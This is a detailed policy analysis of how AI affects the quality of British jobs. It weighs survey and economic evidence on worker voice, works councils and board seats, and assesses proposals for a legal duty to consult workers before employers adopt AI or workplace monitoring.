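The most common benefit is less routine work. The OECD's *The impact of AI on the workplace*, based on nearly 100 case studies, found less tedium and greater engagement among workers, along with some reports of more intense work. But tedious tasks can also provide a rest. If AI takes all the simple claims from a clerk who used to alternate between simple and difficult ones, the clerk loses those breaks, and the work becomes more tiring as well as more interesting.

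AI may also help less experienced staff by giving them advice they would otherwise need from a senior colleague. The TUC notes that some academics expect AI to make access to skills more equal and so widen opportunities. But Anthropic's result suggests that a junior who does good work with AI may learn less from doing it. Whether the junior's job is better depends on whether the employer also provides training or just pays a junior salary for senior work.

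Improved physical safety is the easiest benefit to workers to accept. If a machine lifts heavy loads or inspects dangerous equipment, fewer people get hurt, and the injury records employers already keep would show it. The OECD's case studies found improvements in safety. A draft resolution by the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, or PACE (2026), listed reduced physical strain among AI's benefits, though it relied on the OECD's evidence. The same equipment can also be used to monitor workers. For example, a camera that stops a machine when someone gets too close can also record how long that person spends away from it.

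Disabled workers could gain or lose more than most. Employers told the OECD that people with disabilities were among those AI could help most, by removing some of the barriers they face at work. Some workers told Organise they feared automation would harm disabled and neurodivergent colleagues. Both could easily be right, because speech-to-text software adapts a job to the worker, while a speed target based on the average employee takes no account of a worker's disability.

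### The OECD's surveys

The broadest evidence comes from the OECD's surveys of workers and employers. The results of the 2022 round, which covered over 5,000 workers, were very positive. Mark Pearson (2025), an OECD deputy director, reported that 79% of workers said AI had improved their performance and 63% said it had improved their enjoyment of the job. The OECD's *Using AI in the workplace* (2024) reports that for every AI user who thought the technology had made working conditions worse, more than four thought it had made them better.

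The OECD's four-to-one result differs greatly from Organise's 20% and 21%, but the OECD surveyed different people about different technology. In early 2022, before ChatGPT's release, it surveyed people who used AI in finance and manufacturing, where typical uses included fraud detection and machine maintenance. Organise surveyed people in every sector more than three years later, whether or not they used AI.

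The OECD repeated its surveys in 2026 with new questions, more sectors and a much larger sample. It says the surveys cover more than 22,000 workers and 8,000 employers in 13 countries, including the UK, and that the data are representative. The first brief based on them, *The employment impact of AI*, is about the number of jobs rather than their quality. It finds no widespread displacement so far, but a larger risk for low-skilled workers and those early in their careers.

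According to preliminary figures in the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *ИИ редко приводит к увольнениям* (2026) ("AI rarely leads to redundancies"), 39% of employers using AI increased their staff over the past year and 11% cut staff, while 12% of other employers cut staff. This doesn't show that AI creates jobs, because growing firms may be more able to afford AI.

Only 8% of workers knew of any job cuts linked to AI at their employer. Many colleagues usually hear about a single redundancy, so Organise's 4% looks even less plausible as a national figure for employees. The comparison is rough, because the 8% covers 13 countries and wouldn't include most freelancers' losses.

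Some 16% of workers seriously feared losing their job because of AI within a year. Most of these fears will probably turn out to be wrong, as 71% of employers using AI expected it to have no effect on headcount in that time. But worrying about redundancy for a year makes a job worse even if the redundancy never comes, so a worker with this fear could reasonably have told Organise that AI was making their job worse.

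The 2022 surveys also found that workers tended to report better outcomes from AI where their employer had trained or consulted them. This supports IPPR's case, and it makes sense, since the people who do a job can point out a system's faults before the employer buys it.

There are other explanations. Well-run companies may both consult their staff and choose better tools, and employers may be happier to discuss software that helps people than software that watches them. Workers may also feel better about a system because someone asked their opinion, even if the employer changed nothing. That would still benefit them, but it wouldn't mean consultation had improved the technology. A company could test this more fairly by introducing the same tool at many sites and consulting workers at only some of them.

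### Who is behind the 21% and the 20%

The OECD's four-to-one ratio gives a rough idea of who might account for Organise's near tie. If all of the 20% who reported help used AI themselves, and the OECD's ratio held for the AI users in Organise's survey, about 5% of respondents would be AI users whose jobs had got worse. The other 16%, or three-quarters of everyone who reported harm, would be people who didn't use AI themselves.

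Selection bias in Organise's sample probably accounts for some of them. The ratio may also have fallen since 2022, as employers have given generative AI to many people who never asked for it. The rest would be people who don't use AI much but whose employers use it to direct or watch them, or who compete with it for work.

According to Organise, the respondents who said AI had improved their work tended to be senior or office-based. Retail workers gave strong signs that their jobs were getting worse, and health and social care workers worried about losing skills and being pushed to work faster. Administrative staff also work in offices, but they reported rapid changes to their roles with little consultation. Some technology workers benefited, while others saw AI take over or redesign their roles.

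A near tie is therefore plausible, but the result could easily be 25 to 15 or the reverse in a representative sample. A near tie also describes most people's experience poorly, because it averages a software engineer who chose an AI assistant with a shop worker whose employer bought a tracking system. Organise could show how much this matters by publishing the answers separately for people who use AI and people whose managers use it on them. The social workers would still be hard to classify, since AI has given them both more time with clients and more errors to look for, and Organise's question apparently allowed only one answer.

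## Whether worker power changes what technology does to jobs

The same scheduling program can give a community nurse a sensible or an exhausting round, depending on the goal someone sets for it. In its summary of the report, IPPR writes that workers' ability to influence AI adoption in their own firms will shape who gains from AI across the economy. This can be true only if workers' influence goes beyond being consulted and changes which systems firms buy, how firms use them, or who gets the money the systems make.

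### How influence could change a decision

Workers know things about their jobs that managers don't. A nurse may know that one patient takes ten minutes and another with the same diagnosis takes forty, so a program that allows 25 minutes for each will disrupt the day's schedule. But workers have good reason to keep quiet if the information could help their employer cut jobs. *Organized Labor Versus Robots?* (Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker, 2025) draws on Richard Freeman and Edward Lazear's 1995 argument that elected works councils can improve this kind of communication, and that the job security they provide makes staff more willing to learn skills useful only at their firm.

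Workers' power to block or delay projects changes which ones are profitable. Suppose a firm can spend £1m on an AI system that saves £1.1m in wages, and the people it dismisses lose £300,000 in earnings before they find new jobs. The firm gains £100,000, so it buys the system, although the firm and its workers together are £200,000 worse off. If the workers can hold up the dismissals until the firm covers their losses, it will drop the plan. A system that costs the same and saves the same wages, but also brings in £500,000 of new profit, would still go ahead, because the firm could pay the workers £300,000 and still gain £300,000. Economists call the first kind of system "so-so" automation, because it displaces many workers for little gain in productivity.

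Bargaining over pay changes who gets the gains, but it can also stop a good investment. Suppose a system costs £1m, returns £1.2m and threatens nobody's job. If workers demand a quarter of the return once the firm has spent the money, the firm is left with £900,000, less than it spent. A firm that expected this would not invest. Economists call this problem hold-up, and it is part of the traditional case against giving workers control. *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026) traces that case to a 1979 paper by Michael Jensen and William Meckling, who predicted that workers with a share of control over a firm would start "eating it up", and that capital, jobs and pay would all fall.

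### Why firms might buy the wrong AI

*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) offers an explanation of why firms may not choose AI that helps workers unless workers press for it, even if it also makes them more productive. The paper defines pro-worker technology as technology that makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. A tool that lets novices do experts' work helps the novices but makes the expertise less valuable. Only technology that creates new tasks for people always meets this definition.

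They describe three imaginary tools for aircraft maintenance. Two of them illustrate the choice, because either might keep the planes flying but they would affect mechanics very differently. One guides "any kid with a screwdriver" through a repair, so the airline no longer needs trained mechanics. The other analyses a mechanic's photographs and diagnostic data, recommends tests and completes the paperwork, but still needs someone who understands aircraft.

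Acemoglu and colleagues also compare two products. Empowerment Companion, an AI assistant for cleaners, suggests how to remove a stain and checks the finished work by camera. Amazon's Flex app hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers. They guess that the two products use much the same technology and differ in the intention behind them. They say they can't tell whether employers will eventually find it more profitable to use the cleaners' assistant the way Amazon uses Flex.

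Acemoglu and colleagues explain why firms choose badly in terms of rents, which are pay above what a worker could earn elsewhere. If a specialist earns £50,000 but could earn only £40,000 in another job, an AI system that does the same work for £45,000 saves the firm £5,000. But the economy loses £5,000, because it spends £45,000 to free someone whose next job is worth only £40,000. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms do aim automation at tasks with high rents, and that this reduces workers' earnings. Developers add to the problem if they build what cost-cutting customers ask for, or if their main ambition is AI that can outperform people at everything.

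This argument is awkward for IPPR because workers use power partly to win higher pay. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that managers in conflict with a union may automate to depend on it less. Stronger bargaining over pay could therefore encourage the automation IPPR wants to discourage, unless workers also have a say over the technology. Worker voice is one of nine policy proposals in their essay. They give it one paragraph, where they write that it "could prove valuable" but offer no evidence that it works.

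The essay has other weak points. Acemoglu and colleagues concede that nobody has authoritative estimates of how much AI investment goes into automation, so their claim that firms neglect pro-worker AI is an informal judgement. They also assume that AI will usually be better at assisting experts than at replacing them, which becomes less plausible as AI becomes more reliable. The economist Joshua Gans objects to the concept of pro-worker AI. He shares the wish for more equal outcomes, but writes in *WTF is pro-worker AI* that he doesn't know what the term means, even after reading the essay. The essay's examples give his objection some support. Acemoglu and colleagues "tentatively" count a search tool for patent examiners as pro-worker, but would reconsider if examiners only did their existing tasks faster.

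AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) takes up Gans's critique and argues that technology's effects on jobs are too unpredictable for policymakers to steer. This objection is stronger against governments choosing good AI than against IPPR's plan, in which workers would judge a particular system at their own workplace. Spencer, in *Envisioning the Future of Work*, expects reforms like those Acemoglu and Johnson propose to lose out to a politics that protects capital's power to direct technology.

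### Fifty years of stagnant wages

Nowak's historical argument, in the statement for IPPR, was that wages stagnated for fifty years while profits soared, until the labour movement changed this.

The first half of this closely matches the findings of *Engels' pause* (2009), in which the economic historian Robert Allen compared output per worker with real wages, which are earnings adjusted for the cost of living. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% and real wages by only 12%. Real wages did not grow between 1800 and 1830. Profits rose from about 20% of national income in the late 18th century to over 40% by the middle of the 19th.

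Allen took the 12% from a wage series by Charles Feinstein. Gregory Clark, and later Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf, produced much more optimistic series. Crafts (2020) sets out the results in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*.

| Source of the estimate | Rise in real wages, 1780–1840 |
| --- | --- |
| Feinstein | 12% |
| Feinstein's earnings with Allen's price index | 18% |
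| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Clark | 46.5% |

Crafts also corrected the growth in output per worker to 39%. Wages therefore grew faster than output per worker on Clark's figures, and almost as fast on Humphries and Weisdorf's. Much of Allen and Clark's dispute is over prices. In *Pessimism preserved*, Allen combined what he considered the best parts of Feinstein's and Clark's price indices and got a result much closer to Feinstein's. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer the newer wage data either, so Nowak's account is defensible as far as wages go.

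Crafts nevertheless rejects the idea that capitalists gained at workers' expense. Labour's share of national income is the average real wage divided by output per worker, where the wage is adjusted for the prices of what the economy produces. Allen had only a cost-of-living index to adjust it with. But the prices of British manufactures such as cotton cloth were falling quickly, so wages rose more relative to what workers made than to what they bought. Using output prices, Crafts found that labour's share rose from 55.8% in 1800 to 60.2% in 1860, whereas Allen had it falling to 44.4%. Profits rose from 17.2% of national income in 1770 to 31.3% in 1860, but the matching fall was in the share going to landowners as rent.

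Population growth also held wages down, which may be part of why workers gained little from the new machines. The rate roughly tripled, to 1.13% a year between 1770 and 1820. Crafts estimates that in earlier times this would have cut real wages by about a quarter, but they rose by 11.6%.

The dates are a problem for the second half of Nowak's claim, that the labour movement ended the stagnation. Real wages began to rise steadily around 1840, but unions didn't found the TUC until 1868, and the TUC's own history puts the first peak in union membership at the end of the First World War. In Allen's account, which doesn't involve unions, new technology raised the demand for capital and so the profit rate, owners invested their profits, and by mid-century there was enough capital for wages to rise with productivity. Other historians give more weight to food prices, which import tariffs kept high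 until 1846 and American grain brought down after 1870.

Unions did influence pay later. *Did Joseph Arch Raise Agricultural Wages?*, a study of farm workers' unions in the 1870s, reports a significant but modest effect that shrank after the unions collapsed. In *An Analysis of the Changes in British Workers' Real Wages*, Pencavel (2024) examined more than a century of annual data and found that productivity growth alone explains little of the variation in wage growth. Unions could influence how income gains were divided when their membership was rising. This fits a weaker version of Nowak's claim, in which unions affected how gains were divided but the gains themselves had other causes. The labour movement also campaigned for the vote and for factory laws, and wage data would miss much of what those achieved.

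Cotton weaving could give IPPR a closer parallel. In *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) describe how weavers' real wages failed to rise for decades, even as cotton became one of Britain's largest industries. Automation also pushed workers into unhealthy factories with close surveillance and little autonomy. Workers therefore faced both displacement and degradation, which an average wage would not show. But this history doesn't show that weavers with more power would have done better, since a strong union in one town might only have led employers to move the looms to another.

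### Workers on company boards

Germany offers a better test, because similar firms there have had different rules. German co-determination lets workers elect some members of the supervisory board, which appoints and monitors the executives. Workers hold a third of the seats in firms with 500 to 2,000 employees and half in larger ones, where shareholders have the casting vote. Co-determination also lets employees elect a works council in any workplace with at least five permanent staff. Employees have to take the initiative themselves, and only about 40% of German workers have a council, mostly in large workplaces.

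| Matter | Powers of a works council |
| --- | --- |
| Introducing new technology | The employer must consult it |
| Hiring, dismissals and internal transfers | It has a veto, which a labour court can overrule |
| Working hours, monitoring and performance pay | It decides jointly with the employer |
| Wages | It can't bargain over them, but can negotiate a worker's pay grade |

A German employer can introduce a new AI system after hearing the works council's objections, but needs the council's agreement to use it to monitor staff. The council is therefore better placed to stop surveillance from making jobs worse than to decide whether the firm automates a task.

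A 1994 law change created a natural experiment on board seats for workers. Stock corporations founded before 10 August that year had to keep a third of their supervisory board seats for workers, while smaller ones founded later did not. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) compared firms founded shortly before and after that date. It also used limited liability companies, whose rules had not changed, to account for other differences between older and younger firms.

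They found no effect on wages, on pay inequality within firms or on workers' share of revenue. The results rule out a wage gain of more than about 4%, whereas American estimates of the union pay premium usually run from 10% to 20%. The results didn't support Jensen and Meckling's prediction either, as firms with workers on the board invested at least as much as the others. The study's non-technical summary says these firms had long-term capital stocks 40% to 50% larger, but Jäger and Schoefer now describe their capital intensity as only "slightly higher", if it differed at all.

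Jäger and Schoefer report similar results from France, which introduced worker directors at large firms in 2015 and has much more hostile industrial relations than Germany. With Shakked Noy, they also studied ten major reforms using data on 14 European democracies from 1960 to 2019. They found no significant effect on wage growth, labour's share of income, productivity or economic growth, though the estimates were too imprecise to rule out moderate effects.

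The most likely reason is that shareholders can outvote the workers' representatives. Jäger and Schoefer add that many European firms already involve their staff informally, and that national bargaining and labour law may deal with the same problems. Britain has less of both than Germany, so worker directors could matter more there, or could achieve even less without other institutions to support them. The TUC is asking for a third of seats, the same share as in the 1994 study. None of these studies measured whether boards with worker members chose different technology. But if such boards had greatly changed how firms divide the gains, some of that change should have shown up in pay, so the premise that worker power changes what technology does to jobs is weak for board seats.

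### Works councils and robots

The most relevant study of works councils is by Findeisen and colleagues, who looked at German plants that installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018. They paired production workers at these plants with similar workers in the same industry and type of job at plants that never used robots. The sample had 17,721 workers at 718 plants. Within each pair, either both workers had a works council or neither did. Findeisen and colleagues measured the effect of robots separately for pairs with and without works councils, then took the difference.

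This design compares plants with councils only with each other, so it avoids the problem that they tend to be larger and pay more than plants without councils. The results could still be misleading if one kind of plant, but not the other, tended to make other changes, such as expanding, when it adopted robots. The main result held when Findeisen and colleagues accounted for plant size and other investments, although some estimates became less precise.

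At plants with a council, workers were about 4 percentage points more likely to keep their jobs there if the plant had new robots than if it had none. Robots brought no such benefit at plants without a council. The effect on having a job anywhere was smaller, because most people who left found other work. Robots lowered the chance of being employed after three years by about 1 point where there was no council, and made no difference where there was one. Workers aged 55 or over benefited most from a council, which raised their chance of being in work by 2 points, a large effect for a group in which only about 2.5% were out of work.

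Councils protected workers whose tasks robots could most easily do, though they did not raise pay overall. Routine manual workers avoided pay cuts, which left their wages around 3.5% higher than they would have been without a council. These benefits depended on the local labour market. Councils helped workers keep their jobs where replacements were easy to find, but not where they were scarce, because employers there already had reason to keep their staff. If the same is true in Britain, works councils would matter most when unemployment is high.

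Findeisen and colleagues also tested whether councils lead firms to choose better technology, as the example of the £1m system suggests they would. Plants with councils had as many robots per worker as plants without them, but their share of large industrial robots, which work behind a safety fence and tend to be more productive, was 17 percentage points higher. They also trained a larger share of their staff, and the gap grew from 5 points before the robots to 15 points around their arrival, then fell back to 7.

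Oliver Schlenker, who co-wrote the study, drew a stronger conclusion about productivity. *Technologisation*, a publication of ZEW, the German research institute where he works, quotes him as saying that the gains from robots are higher at plants with a works council. Value added per worker was about 12% higher at those plants than at plants without one before the robots arrived, and 30% higher afterwards. But the comparison covers only about 200 plants, and the 12% figure is very imprecise. In the logarithms the study uses, the gap grew by 0.147, which is less than the standard error of the starting figure alone (0.155). The gap may therefore not have grown, and Findeisen and colleagues call the comparison descriptive, not causal.

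### Insiders, outsiders and slower adoption

The most serious objection to works councils is that they protect people who already have jobs. In the German study, plants that used robots kept more of their existing workers if they had a council, but hired significantly fewer new ones. Total employment changed by the same amount with or without a council.

In Britain, the clearest sign of AI's effect on employment is weaker hiring, especially of junior staff, but people who have not been hired can't vote in works council elections. A council could win a promise of no redundancies, and the firm could keep it by hiring no graduates for three years. IPPR's portable benefits might help some of those graduates, but stronger rights inside firms could make it even harder for them to get hired.

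Evidence that worker power slows the adoption of technology is mixed. Findeisen and colleagues found that plants with works councils were no less likely to adopt robots. In *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice*, Belloc, Burdin and Landini (2022) compared similar Italian firms just above and below the size at which some rules on employee representation change. They found that representation increased investment in advanced technology, training and new processes, though the investment result varied with the type of technology and the details of the calculation. In Germany in 2016, workplaces with councils had less digital technology than others, except where many staff did physically demanding work. This is roughly what we would expect if councils welcome machines that lift heavy things and are warier of other equipment.

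Findings on works councils and productivity also conflict, and the choice of data seems to matter. Mohrenweiser, in *Reconciling the opposing economic effects of works councils across databases*, explains that studies based on one German survey, the IAB Establishment Panel, find that councils raise productivity and profitability, while studies based on the European Company Survey find that they lower both. Findeisen and colleagues used the IAB panel, which is another reason to be careful with the claim about productivity. Their results on who kept a job come from social security records, so this conflict doesn't undermine them.

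Works councils don't remove conflict either. In *Areas of conflict and the role of works councils*, Stettes reports that 56% of German companies in a 2022 survey said new procedures and working methods often led to conflict at work. He found that councils help only under certain conditions.

There is moderate evidence that works councils change how technology affects jobs. They changed how robots affected existing factory workers, mostly for the better and without obvious harm to investment. Nobody has shown that they would do the same for office workers affected by AI, or for people outside the firm.

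### Consultation without a veto

Consultation is the least demanding of IPPR's ideas and has the least direct evidence behind it. In the OECD's surveys, consultation is correlated with better results from AI, but this does not show that it causes them.

The best causal evidence comes from Finland. In 1991, workers at firms with at least 150 employees gained a right to representation in company decisions, in a form each firm negotiated with its staff. This usually led to information sharing and fairly soft influence. Jäger, Schoefer and Jarkko Harju compared firms above and below the threshold and found small gains in pay and larger gains in output per worker, with no sign of lost investment. Firms did not keep their workforces just under 150 to escape the rule, which suggests that managers did not find it very burdensome.

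It is therefore plausible that consultation helps firms use what their workers know, but there is much less evidence that it changes who gains. The Finnish reform also went further than requiring firms to ask for workers' views, and the study did not look at particular technologies.

The German robot results can't fill this gap. German employers only have to consult their works councils about new technology, but a manager who ignores a council's advice about a robot may later need its consent to change shifts, transfer staff or dismiss them. This gives managers more reason to follow the advice. A British duty to consult on AI would need some other way to make employers take workers' views seriously.

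## A legal duty to consult workers about AI

British employers have no general duty to consult their staff before they introduce AI. Four areas of law cover parts of the process, depending on the size of the employer, whether its staff have a union, and what the system does.

### What the law already requires

| Law | When it applies | What the employer must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information and Consultation of Employees (ICE) Regulations 2004 | At least 50 employees, if 2% of them (and no fewer than 15) ask | Negotiate arrangements for informing and consulting staff |
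| Collective redundancy law | 20 or more planned redundancies at one establishment within 90 days | Consult for at least 30 days, or 45 days for 100 or more redundancies |
| Statutory union recognition | More than 20 workers, if a union shows enough support | Bargain over pay, hours and holidays |
| Data protection law | Any employer that uses workers' personal data | Explain how it uses the data, assess high-risk uses and offer safeguards against automated decisions |

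The ICE Regulations come closest to what IPPR wants. According to the official guide, *The Information and Consultation Regulations*, they applied to organisations with at least 150 employees from April 2005 and have covered those with 50 or more since April 2008. But employers have to act only if enough employees ask. *The Employment Rights (Miscellaneous Amendments) Regulations 2019* cut the share who must ask from 10% to 2% in April 2020.

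After a valid request, the employer has three months to open negotiations, which can last another six months. If they fail, default rules eventually apply, and the employer must then consult on decisions likely to change substantially how work is organised. Introducing a large AI system could easily count as such a decision. Workers can therefore use the Regulations to be consulted on AI, but only if they set up the arrangements well before their employer buys a system.

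An existing consultation agreement can make it harder for workers to get a new one. Employers need not discuss a new agreement if less than 40% of the workforce asks for a change, according to the government's guidance, *Informing and consulting employees*. The penalties for employers are also modest. The Central Arbitration Committee, a public body that handles these disputes, can order an employer to comply, and an employer that still refuses faces a penalty of up to £75,000, Personnel Today reported.

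Workers don't have to request redundancy consultation, but it often starts too late to affect the choice of technology. The employer must discuss with a union or elected representatives how to avoid dismissals and try to reach agreement, though it can go ahead if they don't agree. By the time consultation starts, the employer may already have signed the contract for the AI system. The Employment Rights Act 2025 raised the maximum award for failing to consult from 90 to 180 days' pay per worker, but it didn't require consultation to start earlier.

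Statutory recognition gives a union the right to negotiate over the hours that software assigns, but not over the software itself. Employers can agree to bargain over more subjects. Net Lawman notes that they must also give a recognised independent union information for bargaining. Collins and Atkinson (2023), in *Worker voice and algorithmic management in post-Brexit Britain*, argue that unions can use existing bargaining law to influence which technology employers choose. For example, if pay depends on a productivity score, a union bargaining over pay has good reason to ask how the software calculates that score.

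Data protection law also covers platform workers such as delivery riders, but it mostly gives rights to individuals. The UK government's *Make Work Pay* (2026), a consultation document on workplace monitoring, sets out the current rules. Employers must assess the risks before starting intrusive monitoring. If a system makes a significant decision about someone without meaningful human involvement, that person can demand information about the decision, ask for a human to intervene and challenge the result. A worker could use these rights to contest an unfair shift allocation, but not to question whether the employer should have bought the system.

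The Employment Rights Act 2025 did not close this gap. *Workplace surveillance technologies*, by the law firm Osborne Clarke, lists the proposals on monitoring as "not part of" the Act. The Act does make unions stronger. Since 25 August 2026, they have been able to hold statutory ballots electronically or in the workplace, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Implementing the Plan to Make Work Pay and Employment Rights Act* (2026). That should make it easier to call strikes, including those over technology.

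The Act also gives people on zero-hours and low-hours contracts a right to reasonable notice of their shifts, and to payment if the employer cancels them late. These rights are due to take effect in 2027. They will protect a shop worker from erratic scheduling by a manager or by AI, without the worker first having to win a dispute about the software.

### What IPPR and the TUC propose

IPPR wants employers to disclose their use of AI and consult workers about it. Disclosure has to come first, because workers can't object to a system they don't know about. Employers would then consult workers before deploying AI that could significantly affect jobs or working conditions, Eastern Eye reported.

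IPPR also suggests that employers might have to negotiate, but it puts "or even negotiate" in brackets, so it doesn't seem committed to the idea. Under the definition that the UK government takes from Acas, the public advisory service on employment relations, negotiation differs from consultation because its goal is a documented agreement. If negotiations fail, the employer can still install the software unless the law forbids it.

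Workers would use these rights through unions, seats on company boards and what IPPR calls "a new system of Anglo co-determination". IPPR doesn't specify in its summary whether this would mean British works councils that can block monitoring systems, as German ones can, or committees that hear management's plans once a quarter. This matters far more than whether workers are consulted or negotiate, because only a body that can refuse consent can stop an employer.

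IPPR had been more precise about surveillance a year earlier. In May 2025, Evans and Joe Atkinson, a lecturer in employment law at the University of Southampton, wrote IPPR's *Negotiating the future of work*, which found that UK law gave workers "little scope" to influence surveillance technology. The press release, IPPR's *Black employees are at highest risk of being targeted by worker surveillance* (2025), lists their main recommendations:

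- A right to consultation before employers introduce surveillance technology, modelled on redundancy law
- Surveillance as a statutory subject of collective bargaining
- Disclosure of what data employers collect, why, and how they will use it
- Access to tribunals, and financial penalties for employers that break the rules

Bargaining rights would help workers with a recognised union, while a duty to consult elected representatives would also help those without one. IPPR expects workers to face more surveillance if they have no union, a low-skill job or little autonomy. It reports that 73% of Black workers are not union members and 42% are in low-skill roles, so a duty to consult only unions would miss many of the people IPPR is most worried about. However, IPPR inferred these risks from the kinds of jobs people reported in a household survey and did not count who was being monitored.

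Atkinson and Alistair Sackley, a policy officer at the University of Southampton, had already called for stricter rules in the university's *Regulating for the Future of Work*. They wanted a "technology representative" in every workplace, including those without a union. Employers would be barred from using a system unless they gave workers a detailed assessment of it. The law would also ban some systems outright, including those for fully automated dismissal and tools that supposedly read emotions. Unlike consultation, a ban would protect workers who are too scattered or too frightened to speak up, but Parliament would have to know in advance which systems to ban.

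The TUC asks for statutory bargaining over technology, much as IPPR does. Its request for worker directors is more detailed, specifying a third of board seats and a threshold of 250 employees, while IPPR's summary gives no numbers. The German and French results suggest that worker directors would achieve little. They might at least give workers early warning of a big AI project, if the law let them pass the news on.

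### A retailer buys scheduling software

Suppose a retailer has ten shops with 30 employees each, and no recognised union. It wants to buy a program that predicts how many customers will come in each hour and sets everyone's shifts to match, using their availability and past sales.

Under present law, the retailer must tell its staff how it will use their data. If the program profiles them, for example by ranking them on sales, the retailer must also assess the risks. The safeguards against automated decisions apply when a rota significantly affects someone and nobody meaningfully reviews the rotas. A shop manager who regularly changes the program's rotas would be reviewing them meaningfully, but one who just clicks "approve" would not.

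With 300 employees, the retailer is large enough for the ICE Regulations to apply. Two per cent of its staff is six people, but the regulations require at least 15 employees to make a request, which is one in 20. If 15 of them send a request the day they hear about the software, the retailer could take nine months to reach an agreement with them and use the software throughout.

Now suppose the program shows that each shop can manage with three fewer people, and the retailer makes 30 people redundant. If each shop counts as a separate establishment, the retailer has no duty to consult them collectively, because no shop loses 20. The Employment Rights Act 2025 allows ministers to set a second threshold that counts redundancies across the whole business, which would help if they set it low enough. Even then, the retailer could avoid redundancies by cutting the extra hours people work beyond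 their contracts. The staff would lose the same amount of work with no right to collective consultation.

Permanent changes to contracts are harder to impose. The Act restricts "fire and rehire", in which an employer dismisses people who refuse new terms and offers them their jobs back on those terms. In *Make Work Pay* (2026), the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade consulted on how far this protection should cover shift patterns.

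Under IPPR's proposal, the retailer would announce its plan before using the program, then consult its staff. With no union, they would probably elect representatives, who might point out that the program publishes rotas three days ahead, too late for parents to arrange childcare. The retailer could set a minimum of two weeks' notice, which might cost it very little, or it could listen to the representatives and change nothing.

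A duty to negotiate would require the retailer to seek a written agreement on notice periods, but not to reach one. The TUC's rule would also apply, because the retailer has more than 250 employees. Under it, workers would elect three directors on a board of nine, and the other six could outvote them. A company may well buy scheduling software without asking its board, so the worker directors might never see the plan.

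The same retailer could also replace its online customer service team with a chatbot. The staff could lose their jobs, but they would have few data protection rights over the chatbot because it handles customers' data. IPPR's proposed duty would cover the chatbot, and consultation would matter more here than for the rotas because current law offers staff so little protection until redundancies begin.

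### What IPPR leaves undefined

IPPR's summary and press release leave several things undefined that would decide how much the duty achieves, including what counts as AI. A scheduling program that follows fixed rules can be just as bad for staff as one that learns from data. If the duty covered only programs that learn, an employer could avoid it by buying one that follows fixed rules. Defining the duty by a system's effect on workers would be better, and Eastern Eye's account suggests IPPR intends this. But the employer would usually decide which effects are significant, at least until a worker complained.

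It is also unclear when employers would have to consult workers. In its summary, IPPR calls for consultation over the "introduction" of AI, but its press release refers to the "use" of AI, which would include systems already in place. In a letter to its branches, the Communication Workers Union (CWU, 2026), which represents postal and telecoms workers, said it wants consultation before employers finalise decisions to buy or deploy monitoring technology. Before signing a contract, the retailer could still ask the supplier for a two-week notice setting or choose another product, but after signing it might have to pay for the change.

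A duty to consult is harder to apply to software updates than to purchases. A redundancy is a single event, but suppliers add features to software all the time, and an employer may get a new AI tool without having chosen it. If the retailer's supplier updated its program every month and each update required 30 days of consultation, the consultation would never end. But if updates were exempt, the retailer could buy a harmless version and switch on performance scores later without consulting workers.

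The University of Oxford's *Regulating AI at Work* (2026) includes the option of an annual impact assessment of the software an employer uses to manage people, which could help with this. Representatives could then review a year's changes at once. The law could require immediate consultation only when the employer gave a system a new purpose, such as deciding who gets a bonus.

IPPR doesn't specify a minimum employer size either. The duty could borrow a threshold from existing law, which uses more than 20 workers for union recognition and at least 50 employees for the ICE Regulations. A café with eight staff could meet a duty to consult by talking to them at the end of a shift, but would struggle with elections, minutes and fixed deadlines. A simpler duty for small firms seems better than an exemption, since their staff are just as able to spot a bad rota.

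A duty that covered only employees would also miss some of the workers with most to gain. Uber drivers have "worker" status, which gives them fewer rights than employees, and Uber's software has changed their pay and waiting times more than workplace software has changed those of most employees. The UK government accepts that monitoring often has a large effect on platform workers, but points out that they are scattered and struggle to join a union or choose representatives. Freelance translators would be even harder to include because they have no single employer to consult them.

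Penalties are the most important gap, because they determine whether an employer has a reason to comply. If the retailer's average employee earned £16,000 a year, 180 days' pay for all 300 would come to about £2.4 million, which is 32 times the £75,000 maximum penalty under the ICE Regulations. IPPR's 2025 proposal to copy redundancy law could therefore lead to severe or minor penalties, depending on whether it copied the awards as well as the procedure. A £2.4 million penalty would be absurd for failing to discuss a rota program, but a large company could choose to pay £75,000 rather than consult its workers.

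### The government's consultation on monitoring

The government has considered a narrower duty, covering technology that monitors workers. *Make Work Pay*, the TUC's response to the government's consultation, quotes Labour's earlier, firmer commitment that plans for surveillance technology would, "at a minimum", be subject to consultation and negotiation with a view to agreement. Lord Leong repeated the commitment for the government in a written answer in September 2025, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Employment* (2025).

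The government was much less definite by the time it opened its consultation on 8 July 2026. It offered three options, said it had no settled preference, and added that "no intervention remains a legitimate outcome". The proposals cover England, Wales and Scotland but not Northern Ireland.

| Option | What it would do | If an employer ignores it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A: statutory code of practice, with guidance | Set standards based on existing law | A tribunal could raise the compensation in a related claim by up to 25% |
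| B: legal duty to consult and negotiate | Require talks before employers introduce or significantly change monitoring technology | Workers could take the failure to consult to a tribunal |
| C: non-statutory guidance | Explain the law and good practice | No new consequence |

Option A would do little for the retailer's staff. No one could bring a claim just because the retailer ignored the code. If a tribunal awarded £10,000 to someone unfairly dismissed on the basis of the program's data, it could increase the award by up to £2,500 if the retailer had unreasonably ignored the code. An employee who kept their job but got worse shifts would receive nothing. Platform workers would benefit even less because they generally can't claim unfair dismissal.

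Only option B would keep Labour's promise, and it could still be weak or strong. The government writes that under this option employers would not need workers' agreement, and that remedies could focus on the procedure instead of stopping the technology. But it then asks whether employers should need agreement "in specified high-risk cases", which would give workers a veto in those cases, and suggests suspending a system until the employer has consulted properly. A light version might only require the employer to provide information, invite comments and record how it considered them.

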